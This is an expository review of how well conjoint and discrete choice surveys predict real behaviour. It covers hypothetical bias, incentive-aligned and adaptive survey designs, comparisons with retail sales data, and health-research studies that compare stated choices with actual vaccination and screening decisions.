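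Low attention is a related explanation. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues measured how long people spent on each task in four experiments. In the adaptive surveys described below, people whose choices could be binding took about 5% longer per task than people answering hypothetically. They also took longer in the one experiment that compared binding and hypothetical versions of an ordinary conjoint survey. However, their choices were not significantly more consistent. The extra thought apparently did more to change which options people preferred than to reduce random error. This fits the steak example, in which random error alone leaves willingness to pay unchanged. Carelessness makes people overstate what they would pay only if it pushes their answers in a particular direction, such as towards ignoring price.

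People may also answer hypothetical questions in ways that let them think well of themselves. Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter (2012) compared hypothetical and real choices for a contribution to a conservation project and for a restaurant voucher, and found hypothetical bias only for the contribution. People can feel generous just by saying they would donate, but a voucher offers no such reward. Self-image cannot be the whole explanation, because people also overstate their willingness to buy steak. Still, surveys about fair-trade coffee or green electricity call for extra caution, because respondents may overstate even how much they value the moral attribute relative to the others.

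Other respondents may answer strategically, which can bias a survey in either direction depending on what they think the researcher will do with the results. Someone who suspects that a firm will use the survey to set its price has a reason to understate what they would pay. Someone who would like the option of buying a new product has a reason to exaggerate, because they can encourage the firm to launch it and decide later whether to buy.

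Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau (2012) worked out when it is in survey respondents' interest to answer a series of two-option questions about public goods truthfully. They also ran a field experiment with versions ranging from financially binding votes to questions with no direct financial consequences. Their results suggest that people can answer truthfully without a binding payment, provided they believe their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

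The restriction to two options matters when everyone gets the same outcome. If a government will build only the most popular of three parks, a person whose favourite has no chance may do better by choosing their second favourite, as voters sometimes do in elections. A survey about parks may therefore need to offer only two options in each task. A binding conjoint survey about steaks can offer three or more, because the researcher draws one task and gives each participant the steak they chose, whatever the others answered.

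Stéphane Luchini and Verity Watson (2014) ran a laboratory experiment in which they assigned monetary values to the attributes of the options, so they knew which choices were best for each participant. Paying people according to their choices did not make the answers reliable. Researchers cannot observe this kind of error directly with real products, because they do not know what a steak, for example, is worth to the person choosing it. The result suggests that some of the error in choice surveys comes from the difficulty of weighing several attributes at once, which payment does not reduce, though it may motivate people to try harder.

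### Making more surveys binding

Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, found a way to make a survey binding with only one real version of the product, so a firm can use it when most of the options do not exist yet. In this study, the real product was an iPod package. The researcher uses a participant's answers to estimate the most they would pay for the package, then draws a price at random. If the estimate is at least as high as the drawn price, the participant buys the package at that price. Otherwise there is no sale.

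The random price removes the reason to exaggerate or bargain. Suppose the package is worth $150 to someone. If their answers imply $180 and the drawn price is $170, they must pay $20 more than it is worth. If their answers imply $120 and the drawn price is $140, they miss a purchase that would have left them $10 better off. Truthful answers are therefore an equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect to gain by answering differently.

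According to Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues' list, this method raised the hit rate from 21% to 34% for one iPod model and from 17% to 36% for another. Participants chose one of 16 packages or none, and one in 50 received the outcome of their choices. In another method, the researcher keeps a short list of real products secret until the end, then gives the participant the one their answers imply they would like best. In a test with weekend trips, this raised the hit rate from 24% to 41%.

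Both methods depend on a statistical estimate that participants cannot check, so they might provide a weaker incentive than carrying out a choice. Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, found no sign of this in a meta-analysis of 134 results from 34 articles, with 12,980 participants. Incentive alignment improved predictions more for durable goods and services than for non-durable goods, and more when participants had a higher chance of receiving the outcome.

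Schramm reports in the abstract that the hit rate improves by 12% on average. This could mean 12 percentage points, such as a rise from 40% to 52%, or a relative increase of 12%, from 40% to about 45%. Earlier studies fit the first reading better: in the 18 comparisons that Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues list, the median improvement is about 12 points, or nearly 40% in relative terms. But many of those studies were small, and small published studies often overestimate effects, so the second reading is still possible. A firm deciding whether a binding survey is worth the cost should check that it would still pay off if the relative increase were only 12%.

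### Better questions as an alternative

A firm that cannot make its survey binding may be able to improve the questions. In an ordinary conjoint survey, a vegetarian might face many tasks in which every pizza contains meat, so their answers would reveal little about which vegetarian pizza they would buy. An adaptive survey adjusts its tasks to earlier answers. In the version that Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues tested, participants first put together their ideal product from features with listed prices. They then marked which similar products they would consider and named any features they required or ruled out. The products they would consider went into a knockout tournament, where the one they chose in each task advanced to the next round. In most of the experiments, participants finished by rating how likely they were to buy several of the products.

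In the first experiment, 278 people who ate pizza each received €15, part of which was for a pizza menu from a local restaurant. The researchers predicted which of 16 menus each person would choose. Their predictions were correct 22% of the time with a binding ordinary survey, 33% with a hypothetical adaptive survey and 49% with a binding adaptive survey.

An experiment with food processors included all four combinations, with 100 to 110 people in each. Participants had a one-in-30 chance of winning a food processor plus the change from €400. The researchers predicted three choices by each person who took a survey. They also predicted the shares choosing each option in five tasks answered by a separate group of 107 people, who had taken no conjoint survey. Averaging the results over the tasks gives:

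| Survey | Hit rate | Mean absolute error of predicted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hypothetical | 22.5% | 9.4 points |
| Ordinary, binding | 32.4% | 8.6 points |
| Adaptive, hypothetical | 37.6% | 7.1 points |
| Adaptive, binding | 45.7% | 6.8 points |

Binding choices raised the hit rate by 8 to 10 points but reduced the average error in shares by less than one point. In both the ordinary and the adaptive survey, binding choices made the share predictions worse in two of the five tasks. Most research on incentive alignment reports hit rates, so a firm that wants to forecast market shares should expect a smaller benefit than the published gains in hit rate.

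The adaptive design reduced the share error more than binding choices did. The hypothetical adaptive survey and the binding ordinary survey did not differ significantly in predicting individual choices. A firm without a finished product could therefore get much of the same improvement from an adaptive survey, though the interview would take longer. According to Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg's *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, incentive alignment is more effective in adaptive surveys, but in the food-processor experiment it helped both kinds of survey about equally.

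### Laboratory purchases and real markets

Binding choices, which researchers usually treat as the true measure when testing hypothetical ones, also depend on how the researcher runs the experiment. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's analysis, the apparent bias was much larger in studies that held practice auctions before the real one. For everyday goods, the predicted overstatement with indirect methods was 46% in these studies and 19% in studies where the researcher only explained the procedure. Since practice auctions teach people how to bid for real, they may have lowered the real bids rather than raised the hypothetical ones. Schmidt and Bijmolt also cite an experiment in which people bid more for products displayed in front of them than for pictures of the same products.

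Laboratory purchases also differ from ordinary ones. Participants often spend money the researcher has just given them, although Schmidt and Bijmolt found no significant effect of participation fees or starting balances. Participants also have to decide on the spot, while a shopper can wait for a sale. A participant who chooses "none" keeps the money, but a shopper who rejects everything in a shop often buys from a competitor instead.

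Binding choices can therefore correct the error that arises when respondents don't have to pay, but the survey may still forecast sales poorly. Chang, Lusk and Norwood tested forecasts by comparing hypothetical and binding choices with retail sales. Wlömert and Eggers (2016), in *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis*, tested them by checking whether their respondents had adopted a new service five months after its launch.

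## Predicted shares compared with recorded sales

When a product is already on sale, researchers can use a survey to predict each brand's share at the prices shops charged, then check the prediction against checkout records. This tests the part-worths, the scale and the choice of respondents together. It also tests whether preferences determine sales, which also depend on factors surveys rarely cover, such as which brands a shop stocks. An accurate forecast is therefore strong evidence for the survey. Because any of these factors can make a forecast inaccurate, an error is only weak evidence that people answered untruthfully.

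### A survey in five grocery stores

*Predicting Actual Sales with CBC* (Orme and Heft, 1999) describes a very successful test. Interviewers approached shoppers at regular intervals in five grocery stores, and 600 of them took a computer survey about a type of product they often bought. Of these, 246 answered about one food, 149 about another food, and 205 about a non-food product. In each of 15 tasks, they chose "none" or one of several pictures of the brands' packages, at prices up to about 25% above or below average. The survey included an unimportant feature, such as the shape of the bottle, to keep people from realizing that the research was about prices.

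The client that had commissioned the survey supplied 52 weeks of checkout records for each type of product. Orme and Heft selected eight sets of weeks with stable prices and compared the actual shares with the predictions of five models:

| Model | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One set of part-worths for everybody | 4.65 points | 0.905 |
| The same, with a separate price effect for each brand | 3.92 points | 0.951 |
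| Six latent classes | 3.14 points | 0.967 |
| The same, with a separate price effect for each brand | 3.31 points | 0.967 |
| Separate part-worths for each person | 2.87 points | 0.973 |

The individual-level model's error was 38% lower than that of the simplest pooled model. Orme and Heft had expected to adjust the scale to match the market, but did not need to. Their respondents apparently chose about as consistently in the survey as shoppers did in stores, which the survey alone could not have shown.

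Some of the remaining error may come from chance variation in the sales, which no model could predict. The non-food product sold only about five units a week in each store, or 25 across all five. If a brand's long-run share is 20%, its share of 200 purchases over eight weeks will typically differ from that by about 2 percentage points by chance.

However, the correlation of 0.973 is less impressive than it looks. The study covered only 14 brands, most of which appeared several times at slightly different prices, and a brand that outsells its rivals in March usually outsells them in June. The client could probably have predicted most of the differences between brands from the previous year's sales, but Orme and Heft did not compare their models with such a forecast. Their result is good evidence that a survey can reproduce a market's shares without sales data, but it does not show whether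 the survey adds much for a firm that already has that data.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The people surveyed shopped in the same stores that supplied the sales records, and they chose among a few familiar brands in the most common package size. Orme and Heft discarded 45 of the 156 weeks, or 29%, because prices had recently changed. This is reasonable for testing whether a survey measures lasting preferences, but retailers need predictions for those weeks too. In the non-food category, premium and discount brands had very different amounts of shelf space, so the researchers modelled the two groups separately. They therefore seem not to have tested whether the survey could predict how sales would divide between the groups. Orme also worked for Sawtooth Software, which had a commercial interest in a good result.

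### A second bottle

Orme and Heft used one product from their study to show why modelling differences between people might help. Brand A came in a square bottle and had a predicted share of 16.7%. They then simulated adding an identical product in a round bottle, although respondents did not care about the shape. The pooled model raised the brand's combined share to 28.1%, a gain of 68%, for the same reason that it predicts fewer drivers when a red bus is added alongside a blue one. The gain was 47% with two latent classes, 25% with six, and 11% with individual part-worths.

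The gain shrinks because people who dislike Brand A in a square bottle also dislike it in a round one. A pooled model averages them with the brand's loyal buyers, so it gives everybody a small chance of choosing the new bottle. This averaging also distorts the predicted effects of a price cut. When Orme and Heft simulated a 20% price cut on the square bottle, the pooled model predicted that every other product would lose 8% of its share. The individual-level model predicted that Brand A's round bottle would lose 25% of its share and that Brand E, whose buyers rarely consider Brand A, would lose only 2%.

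The round bottle was imaginary, so no sales can confirm the figure of 11%. That figure is more believable than 68%, but a real second bottle might gain more than 11% just by taking up a second place on the shelf.

### Why sales differ from preferences

Recorded sales can differ from predicted shares because some shops don't stock every product. The three products in the earlier example had predicted shares of 51%, 31% and 19%. If only 60% of shops stock the most popular one, and shoppers elsewhere choose between the other two, the shares of sales become 30%, 43% and 26%. The most popular product drops to second place even though everybody answered the survey truthfully and the model describes their preferences exactly.

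More generally, a product's share is an average over the sets of products that shoppers actually choose from:

share of product i = Σ q(S) × P(i | S)

Here S is a set of products, q(S) is the proportion of purchases in which the shopper chooses from exactly that set, and P(i | S) is the chance of choosing product i from it. An ordinary market simulation assumes that every shopper chooses from the full list. Low awareness has the same effect as poor distribution, since a shopper who has never heard of a brand is unlikely to consider it. Shelf space can matter even when every shop stocks every brand, because a hurried shopper may not notice a single packet beside three rows of a rival brand.

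In Sawtooth Software's 1999 conference proceedings, Jay Weiner compared predictions for seven brands of a packaged product with a year of market data. The simplest model overpredicted the shares of two small brands, at 7.8% against an actual 1.5% and 10.4% against an actual 4.2%. It underpredicted the share of a premium brand, at 2.7% against an actual 8.1%. Limited distribution or awareness could explain the two overpredictions, because every brand in a survey gets equal space on the screen. Random error in the answers would also raise the predicted shares of small brands, so the mismatch alone does not identify the cause.

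Weiner tried six combinations of model and question format. When he left out an option for "some other brand", the average error ranged from 1.8 to 4.4 points. Splitting the seven brands' combined share equally among them would have produced an error of about 3.8 points. Only three of the six combinations clearly did better than that, and the lowest error is partly luck because it is the best of six results. His models also ignored promotions, while the sales included discounted and coupon purchases.

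Promotions make shares over short periods especially hard to predict because people stock up. In one of Orme and Heft's food categories, sales rose as much as sixfold when a brand was on offer. If a brand normally sells 20 of every 100 units and its sales rise to 120 while its rivals still sell 80, its share for that week is 60%. Its buyers may then need no more for a month. A respondent who chooses the brand at the lower price is truthfully reporting a preference, but the survey does not record how many packets they would buy.

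Sales also give more weight to people who buy more. If a tenth of customers buy five times as often as the rest, that tenth accounts for 36% of purchases. A survey that counts every respondent equally will underestimate the sales shares of the brands these frequent buyers prefer.

A survey can also go out of date. Markus Feurstein, Martin Natter and Leonhard Kehl, writing in the same proceedings, studied mineral water in a market where a legal change had just allowed domestic firms to sell it in plastic bottles. They surveyed 128 people in three shopping centres and compared the predictions for eight brands with 95 weeks of sales. They mainly measured the fraction of the variation in each brand's share that a model explained. Predicting a brand's average share every week would score zero. None of the six models reached 10% without an adjustment to known shares.

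However, the same forecasts had R-squared values of about 60% to 73%. This measure ignores whether a forecast is consistently too high or too low, so the models predicted the rises and falls largely correctly but got the levels wrong. The researchers found that the estimated effects of price stayed valid for longer than the brands' overall positions. A manager could have learned roughly how a price cut would change a brand's share, but not what the share would be. *Improving predictive validity of choice-based conjoint models* (Natter and Feurstein, 2000) also found that an unadjusted model did not accurately predict the shares of eight brands.

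For a master's thesis written with the research firm SKIM, *Identifying variables impacting external validity of conjoint analysis*, Schipper (2021) compiled surveys of everyday goods such as batteries, cigarettes and dairy products. The gap between predicted and actual shares was related to distribution and was larger in markets with more products. It was smaller for products that people buy often and in surveys with more respondents. These are correlations across commercial studies that may differ in other ways, but they fit the view that even an accurate model of preferences needs accurate market information to predict shares.

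### Whether individual differences help in a whole market

In *Real world performance of choice-based conjoint models* (2002), Natter and Feurstein tested whether the advantage that Orme and Heft found holds more widely. They used four commercial pricing studies covering 43 products and about two years of weekly sales to compare a pooled model, a latent-class model and an individual-level hierarchical Bayes model. All three predicted sales about equally well, although models that allow for individual differences usually predict held-out answers better. Natter and Feurstein concluded that differences among respondents do not carry over to a whole market, and that a pooled model is enough for predicting shares.

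In *Individual level or segmentation based market simulation?* (Natter and Feurstein, 1999), the latent-class and individual-level models both had an average error of 4.2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.69 with actual shares. The four studies covered 43 products, so the average share was about 9%, and the average error was nearly half of that. This is much worse than Orme and Heft's result, and closer to what a firm should expect if it surveys the public rather than the customers of five particular stores.

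In these studies, hierarchical Bayes predicted held-out answers better than the latent-class model but forecast sales no better. Held-out answers come from the same people as the fitting data, so a model can predict them better by learning those people's tastes in detail, even if their tastes are not typical of the market.

Small samples make this problem worse. The smallest of the three latent classes in the mineral water study contained 14% of the 128 respondents, or about 18 people. The study had to estimate both the size of a national group and its preferences from their answers. *The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models* gives a more general reason why simple models can do well. They often predict more accurately even when a more complex model is the true one, because the extra parameters are hard to estimate precisely. Krieger and colleagues' explanation for the success of pooled models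 applies less easily here, because people plainly disagree about brands.

The conflict with Orme and Heft is also smaller than it first appears. Their latent-class and individual-level models were significantly better than the simplest pooled model, but not significantly better than the pooled model with a separate price effect for each brand. Their respondents came from the stores whose sales the models predicted, so any differences between respondents were more likely to exist among the buyers too.

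Models that predict shares equally well can still differ in the substitution they predict and the prices they imply. As long as the same brands stay on the shelves, a pooled model can get their shares about right even if it doesn't capture who would switch to what. Substitution matters more when a firm launches a near-copy of its own product, as with the round bottle. For pricing, three models based on the same survey answers gave different most profitable prices for one brand's 1.5-litre bottle of mineral water. Compared with the price from the latent-class model, the pooled model's was 14% lower and the individual-level model's was 20% higher.

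### Binding choices and supermarket sales

In *How Closely Do Hypothetical Surveys and Laboratory Experiments Predict Field Behavior?*, Chang, Lusk and Norwood (2009) tested whether making answers binding improves forecasts of retail sales for ground beef, wheat flour and dishwashing liquid. Their data came from hypothetical choices, binding choices and binding rankings, in which people put the products in order instead of picking one.

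They also compared three models: an ordinary logit, a random parameter logit and an independent availability logit. In the random parameter logit, part-worths vary between people. The independent availability logit gives each product its own chance of being among those a shopper considers, which is one way to estimate the q(S) in the formula above.

Overall, they found that the experiments predicted shopping well. Both binding methods did better than hypothetical choices, and binding rankings did best. An earlier version, *External Validity of Hypothetical Surveys and Laboratory Experiments* (Chang, Lusk and Norwood, 2008), described the overall validity more cautiously as "reasonably high". It added that the random parameter logit could predict better than the ordinary logit, but that the two did equally well in some circumstances. This agrees with Natter and Feurstein's finding that the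 more complex model is not reliably better at predicting sales.

Rankings may owe their success more to the extra information they provide than to payment. Picking one product out of four reveals three pairwise comparisons, while ranking all four reveals all six. Since no group ranked products hypothetically, Chang and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement over hypothetical choices came from ranking and how much from having to pay. The comparison between hypothetical and binding choices is the better evidence that incentives improve sales forecasts, because it does not mix these two effects.

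*A Comparison of Choice Experiments and Actual Grocery Store Behavior* (Hudson, Gallardo and Hanson, 2012) compared survey choices with sales of freshwater prawns at a supermarket in Germantown, Tennessee. The supermarket agreed to sell the prawns at prices the researchers set at random, from $5.99 to $13.99 a pound, in five separate weeks. Shoppers did not know they were part of an experiment. Over the same months, the researchers posted a survey to 2,000 addresses in the area, asking people to choose prawns, shrimp, lobster or nothing.

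In those five weeks the store sold 36 pounds of prawns, 123 of shrimp and 132 of lobster, so prawns had a 12% share. The weekly figures show that a small sales test can be unreliable. Customers bought 14 pounds of prawns at $5.99 and 13 pounds at $13.99, but none at $9.99. The store set its own shrimp prices, which happened to be lowest in the two weeks when prawns were cheapest. Some customers who would have bought the cheap prawns may therefore have bought cheap shrimp instead.

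Hudson and colleagues fitted four models to the survey data and concluded that how well the survey predicted market shares depended on the model and on how much control they had in the store. With so few recorded sales, a match or mismatch with any one model's predictions is weak evidence. Hudson and colleagues argue that controlling a store more tightly makes its customers' behaviour less realistic, so researchers cannot simply remove every difference between the survey and the store.

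Even real purchases in an experiment may not match ordinary sales. Hudson and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which Jayson Lusk, J. Ross Pruitt and Bailey Norwood ran a binding experiment inside a grocery store. The experiment overestimated market shares compared with sales records, although the difference was within the margin of error.

### Comparing two products

*Predictive Validation of Multiattribute Choice Models* (Srinivasan and deMaCarty, 1999) proposed a test that avoids some of the problems of checking predictions against whole markets. A firm picks two of its products that were sold at about the same time with similar marketing support, and compares the ratio of their sales with the ratio of their predicted shares.

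To see why this helps, write a product's sales as N × m × P, where N is the number of buyers in the market, P is the predicted share and m is a multiplier for distribution, advertising and the like. For products A and B,

sales of A / sales of B = (m_A / m_B) × (P_A / P_B)

The number of buyers cancels in the ratio of A's sales to B's. If the two products had equal support, the multipliers cancel too, so the firm does not need to know how much a typical advertising campaign adds to sales. In a logit model with one set of part-worths, IIA means that competitors left out of the survey do not affect the ratio either. If people's preferences differ, a missing competitor can change the ratio by taking a larger share of A's customers than of B's.

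Srinivasan and deMaCarty applied the test to studies at Hewlett-Packard. Four such tests supported a survey method in which people rate attributes directly rather than choose among products, so they are only indirect evidence about stated-choice experiments. The test also requires someone to judge whether two products had similar support. If that person already knows the sales, they may be tempted to decide that a badly predicted pair was not comparable.

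Chapman, Alford and colleagues made a similar comparison for a computer accessory in *CBC vs. ACBC* (2009). Their team was about to launch Product A when a competitor released Product B, which had the same price but was better on one important feature. The team decided that it would upgrade A if fewer than 25% of people would choose A over B. The researchers gave 400 people both an ordinary conjoint survey and an adaptive one.

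The ordinary survey predicted that 43.5% would choose A, and the adaptive survey predicted 33.0%, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. Six months later, A accounted for 34.6% of the two products' combined sales. The adaptive survey was much closer, but both led to the same recommendation, to leave A unchanged.

Neither survey predicted shares accurately when the researchers added two other products. Before any adjustment to known shares, the average error across the four products was 12.7 points for the ordinary survey and 12.9 for the adaptive one. Predicting 25% for each product would have produced an average error of 8.4 points. The adaptive survey had been accurate when it compared only A and B, but with four products it predicted almost equal shares for them, while B actually sold nearly twice as much as A. Its success in the two-product comparison may therefore have been partly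 luck.

Chapman and colleagues also let 100 respondents choose between A and B and keep their choice for free. Of these, 53 chose A, so the adaptive survey was off by 20 points for people from its own sample but by less than 2 for the market. The small number of people explains part of the difference, since the margin of error was 10 points. Respondents also saw a fuller product description in the giveaway, like one in an online shop, and some may already have owned one of the products. The ordinary survey would have seemed better if tested only against the giveaway, even though the adaptive survey predicted sales more accurately.

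Tests of shares and ratios also don't check predictions of how many people will buy at all. In a study in Sawtooth Software's 1999 proceedings, Paul Wollerman asked people how likely they were to return various product registration cards and compared their answers with actual return rates. The predictions fitted the relative success of different cards reasonably well, but people greatly overestimated how often they would return one. A company could have used the survey to choose a card, but not to plan how many staff it needed to process the replies.

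### The tests that firms do not publish

Most of the data for such tests belongs to firms that have little reason to show competitors how accurately their surveys predict sales. Orme and Heft could not name the grocery chain, the products or the brands, so nobody can repeat their analysis on the same market. Hudson and colleagues report that retailers are often reluctant to take part because their sales data are confidential. Grebitus, Colson and Menapace (2012), in *A Comparison of Hypothetical Survey Rankings with Consumer Shopping Behavior*, found the literature comparing food studies with actual purchases "surprisingly small" and listed only four earlier examples, not all of them choice surveys.

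Orme and Heft argue that the lack of published tests does not mean that conjoint analysis fails, since a failing method would not have stayed so popular. But a method can stay popular even if its users rarely check its predictions. Feurstein and his co-authors cite a survey of European research firms in which only 9% of conjoint projects tested predictions on held-out answers, which are far easier to obtain than sales data.

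Secrecy alone would only make the evidence scarce, but the evidence may also be misleading because successful forecasts are more likely to be published. A research agency can use an accurate forecast to attract clients, while a client whose product failed may prefer not to discuss it. If the average error varied between studies with a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 2, and only the most accurate third were published, readers would see an average error of about 3.8 points, even if every published study were honest.

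Within each study, researchers also decide which weeks count as stable, which competitors to include and which of several models to report first. Orme and Heft gave sensible reasons for their choices and called for others to replicate the result. But a researcher who can see the sales while making such decisions may unknowingly favour the options that improve the fit.

Some unfavourable results are published. Unadjusted models of mineral water, reported at the same conference as Orme and Heft's success, explained less than a tenth of the variation in shares, and Chapman and colleagues reported their poor predictions along with their good one. *Reality Check* states that part-worths from surveys often show "marked inconsistencies" with those inferred from the market. But there is no list of all the commercial surveys whose predictions were later compared with sales, so nobody can calculate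 how often they were accurate. The average error in published studies is best treated as a low estimate of the error in an ordinary commercial survey.

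## Following the same people from survey to real decision

Sales records show how many people bought each product, but not whether they were the people a survey model predicted would buy it. Researchers can check this by surveying people shortly before a real decision and then finding out what each of them did. Most such tests come from health research, because clinics and national registers already record who had a vaccine or a screening test. Unlike sales data, this design follows the same people from survey to decision, and usually everyone receives the same offer, so shelf space and distribution don't affect the results.

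The researcher fits a model to the survey answers, describes the real offer using the survey's attributes, and calculates each person's utility from accepting and from declining. If accepting has the higher utility, the model predicts that the person will accept.

### Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns

Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, surveyed Dutch parents of babies less than two weeks old, before the Netherlands offered hepatitis B vaccination to all newborns. Each parent completed four tasks, choosing the situation in which they would be more inclined to vaccinate. The situations differed in whether parents knew the risk of infection, whether their friends vaccinated, and where they had heard a rumour about a child who went to hospital after the vaccine. Four weeks later, parents who had agreed to a follow-up received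 a real offer of a combined vaccine that included hepatitis B. The researchers then looked up in the national vaccination register what 247 of them had done:

| | Model predicted acceptance | Model predicted refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who accepted | 191 | 17 | 208 |
| Parents who refused | 33 | 6 | 39 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual takers whom a model correctly predicts, here 191 of 208, or 92%. Specificity is the share of actual refusers whom it correctly predicts, here 6 of 39, or 15%. A high value of one means little without the other, because a model that predicted acceptance for everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

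The model was right about 80% of the parents. Since 84% accepted the vaccine, predicting that everyone would accept would have been right more often. Of the parents the model predicted would accept, 85% did, compared with 74% acceptance among those it predicted would refuse. With only 23 predicted refusers, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of the errors may have come from how the researchers had to make the offer. Their ethics board required a letter asking parents to inform their family doctor, and material explaining that insurance covered any harm from the study. Both could have put off parents who had meant to accept. The 247 parents were only 27% of those who returned the survey, and they were better educated and more favourable to vaccination than the rest.

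### Two meta-analyses

Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, combined six studies with 844 predictions and estimated an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 34%. Overall, the predictions were right 75% of the time, but 76% of people accepted what they were offered, so always predicting acceptance would have been just as accurate.

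In *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (2025), Zhang, Ho and colleagues found 14 studies, including all eight that Quaife and colleagues had reviewed, and combined the ten that had data on individuals. Sensitivity was almost the same as in the earlier review, at 89%, but specificity was higher, at 52%. The area under the curve, which summarizes how well predictions separate takers from refusers on a scale from 0.5 (random guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction), rose from 0.60 to 0.81.

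| Analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quaife and colleagues, six studies | 88% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ten studies | 89% | 52% | 0.81 |
| Zhang and colleagues, new studies only | 92% | 59% | 0.87 |
| Zhang and colleagues, without three studies by one author | 85% | 39% | – |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that prediction has improved, but three of the ten studies share an author, Esther de Bekker-Grob, and without them specificity is close to the earlier estimate (last row). The two reviews also used different counts for some of the same studies. For a French study of sleep apnoea by Krucien and co-authors (2015), Quaife and colleagues counted three people who refused a breathing machine and two who refused an oral appliance. Zhang and colleagues counted 81 and 61, and their specificity for both treatments was about 30 percentage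 points higher.

Accuracy also varied widely from study to study. Zhang and colleagues attribute 97% of the variation in sensitivity and 95% of that in specificity to real differences between studies rather than chance. Specificity ranged from 6% to 94%, and the 95% confidence interval for its average runs from 32% to 72%. Someone planning a new service therefore cannot assume that their survey will perform like the average one.

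Sensitivity was higher for prevention, such as vaccines and screening, than for treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that decisions about prevention are simpler, but the popularity of prevention could also explain the difference. If nearly all respondents favour a vaccine, a model will predict that nearly everyone accepts it, and so will correctly identify most of those who do. Specificity was higher for surveys in clinical settings such as hospitals, where patients may have the real decision in mind. Predictions were about equally good for single actions and for treatments requiring a longer commitment, although the studies generally did not follow people long enough to see who stopped treatment.

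Specificity may also depend on whom researchers manage to follow up. Quaife and colleagues found higher specificity in studies that obtained records of the real decision for more of their respondents, and in surveys with more options per task. Both patterns are tentative because there were only six studies.

A simple benchmark is to predict the more common decision for everybody. In six of the twelve sets of predictions that Zhang and colleagues list, this would have been right more often than the model. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because a forecaster does not know in advance which decision will be more common. Still, it shows that an accuracy of 80% or 90% may reflect how popular an offer is rather than how well the model distinguishes between people.

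### From individual errors to predicted uptake

Suppose a clinic offers a screening test to 1,000 people, of whom 300 will accept. With a sensitivity of 89%, the model identifies 267 of the 300. With a specificity of 52%, it also predicts acceptance for 336 of the 700 who will decline. It therefore predicts that 603 people will accept, about twice the true number, and only 44% of those 603 will actually do so. In general, if u is the true uptake,

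predicted uptake = sensitivity × u + (1 − specificity) × (1 − u)

| True uptake | Predicted uptake | Predicted takers who accept | Predicted refusers who decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 17% | 98% |
| 30% | 60% | 44% | 92% |
| 50% | 69% | 65% | 83% |
| 80% | 81% | 88% | 54% |
| 95% | 87% | 97% | 20% |

When the true uptake is 80%, the forecast is very close, but only because two kinds of error nearly cancel. Of 1,000 people, the model wrongly predicts that 96 will accept and 88 will decline. Many of the health studies tested popular offers, so a close match between their predicted and actual totals is weak evidence that a similar model could forecast demand for an unpopular offer.

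Quaife and colleagues conclude that predictions of acceptance are more reliable than predictions of refusal, but the table shows that this depends on uptake. It is true when 80% of people accept. When only 30% accept, predicted refusals are right 92% of the time and predicted acceptances less than half the time. A planner needs to know how many of the people predicted to accept will do so, which sensitivity doesn't measure because it is calculated only from people who did accept.

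The table holds sensitivity and specificity constant as uptake changes, but in practice they may vary. A survey about a service that almost nobody wants would probably produce fewer false predictions of acceptance than the first row shows. Two of the studies that Zhang and colleagues list had a true uptake near 30%, but their predictions differed greatly in accuracy. Chua and co-authors (2016) studied heart-health checks in Scottish pharmacies. Their model predicted that 82% of people would have the check, but only 29% did. In Thailand, Muadthong and Kessomboon (2022) studied a short conversation with a pharmacist about drinking. Their model predicted that 33% of people would take part, and 27% did.

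The Thai model failed to identify who would take part, although its forecast of the total looks like the better one. Of the 54 people predicted to take part, only 12 (22%) did, compared with 29% of those predicted to refuse. A pharmacy could have used the predicted total to plan staffing, but inviting only the people predicted to take part would have been no better than inviting people at random.

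These totals come from sorting each person into "accept" or "decline". A forecaster can instead add up everyone's probability of accepting, as an ordinary market simulation does. If 1,000 people each have a 60% chance of accepting, sorting them predicts 1,000 acceptances, while adding up the probabilities predicts 600. If the probabilities are right, the sum is the better forecast of the total, because sorting counts people who are only slightly inclined to accept as certain to do so.

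In the hepatitis B study, sorting the parents predicted an uptake of 91%, while averaging probabilities over the estimated range of preferences predicted 76%. The actual uptake was 84%. The 76% prediction had a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 94%, so the study cannot show which method is more accurate. It does show that the same survey answers can produce an overestimate or an underestimate, depending on the calculation.

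### Influenza vaccination and the people who did otherwise

*Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2020) is the most encouraging of these studies. It compared patients' survey responses about influenza vaccination with records of who actually had the vaccine. Of 499 people, 377 had complete data. According to Zhang and colleagues' counts, the model correctly predicted the choices of 93% of people who had the vaccine (sensitivity) and 76% of those who didn't (specificity). It was right for about 87% of people overall, compared with about 65% if it had predicted vaccination for everybody. The model distinguished between the two groups much better than the hepatitis B model, which barely did so.

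De Bekker-Grob and colleagues report that the model predicted 91% of individual choices correctly, but also that 13% of people acted differently from their stated choices. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they must come from different calculations. The 91% may be an average of probabilities rather than a count of people.

The researchers then interviewed people whose answers and actions differed. Their explanations involved attitudes, intentions, support from others, practical barriers and whether they had planned how to get the vaccine. The survey had asked people to trade off features of the vaccination, but de Bekker-Grob and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to be stopped by something else, such as their goals, religion or social norms. They recommend studying both the reasons for taking an action and the obstacles to it before designing the survey.

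Some people want the influenza vaccine but never make an appointment, and a better estimate of how much people value protection would not help to identify them. Adding ease of getting an appointment as an attribute might help a little, but respondents may underestimate how often small obstacles will stop them. A researcher could instead ask whether people have already planned when and where to get vaccinated.

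Influenza vaccination is also unusually easy to predict because people face the same decision every year, so someone who had the vaccine last autumn can report what they normally do. People surveyed about a new vaccine have no such habit to report, so predictions may be less accurate even with the same methods.

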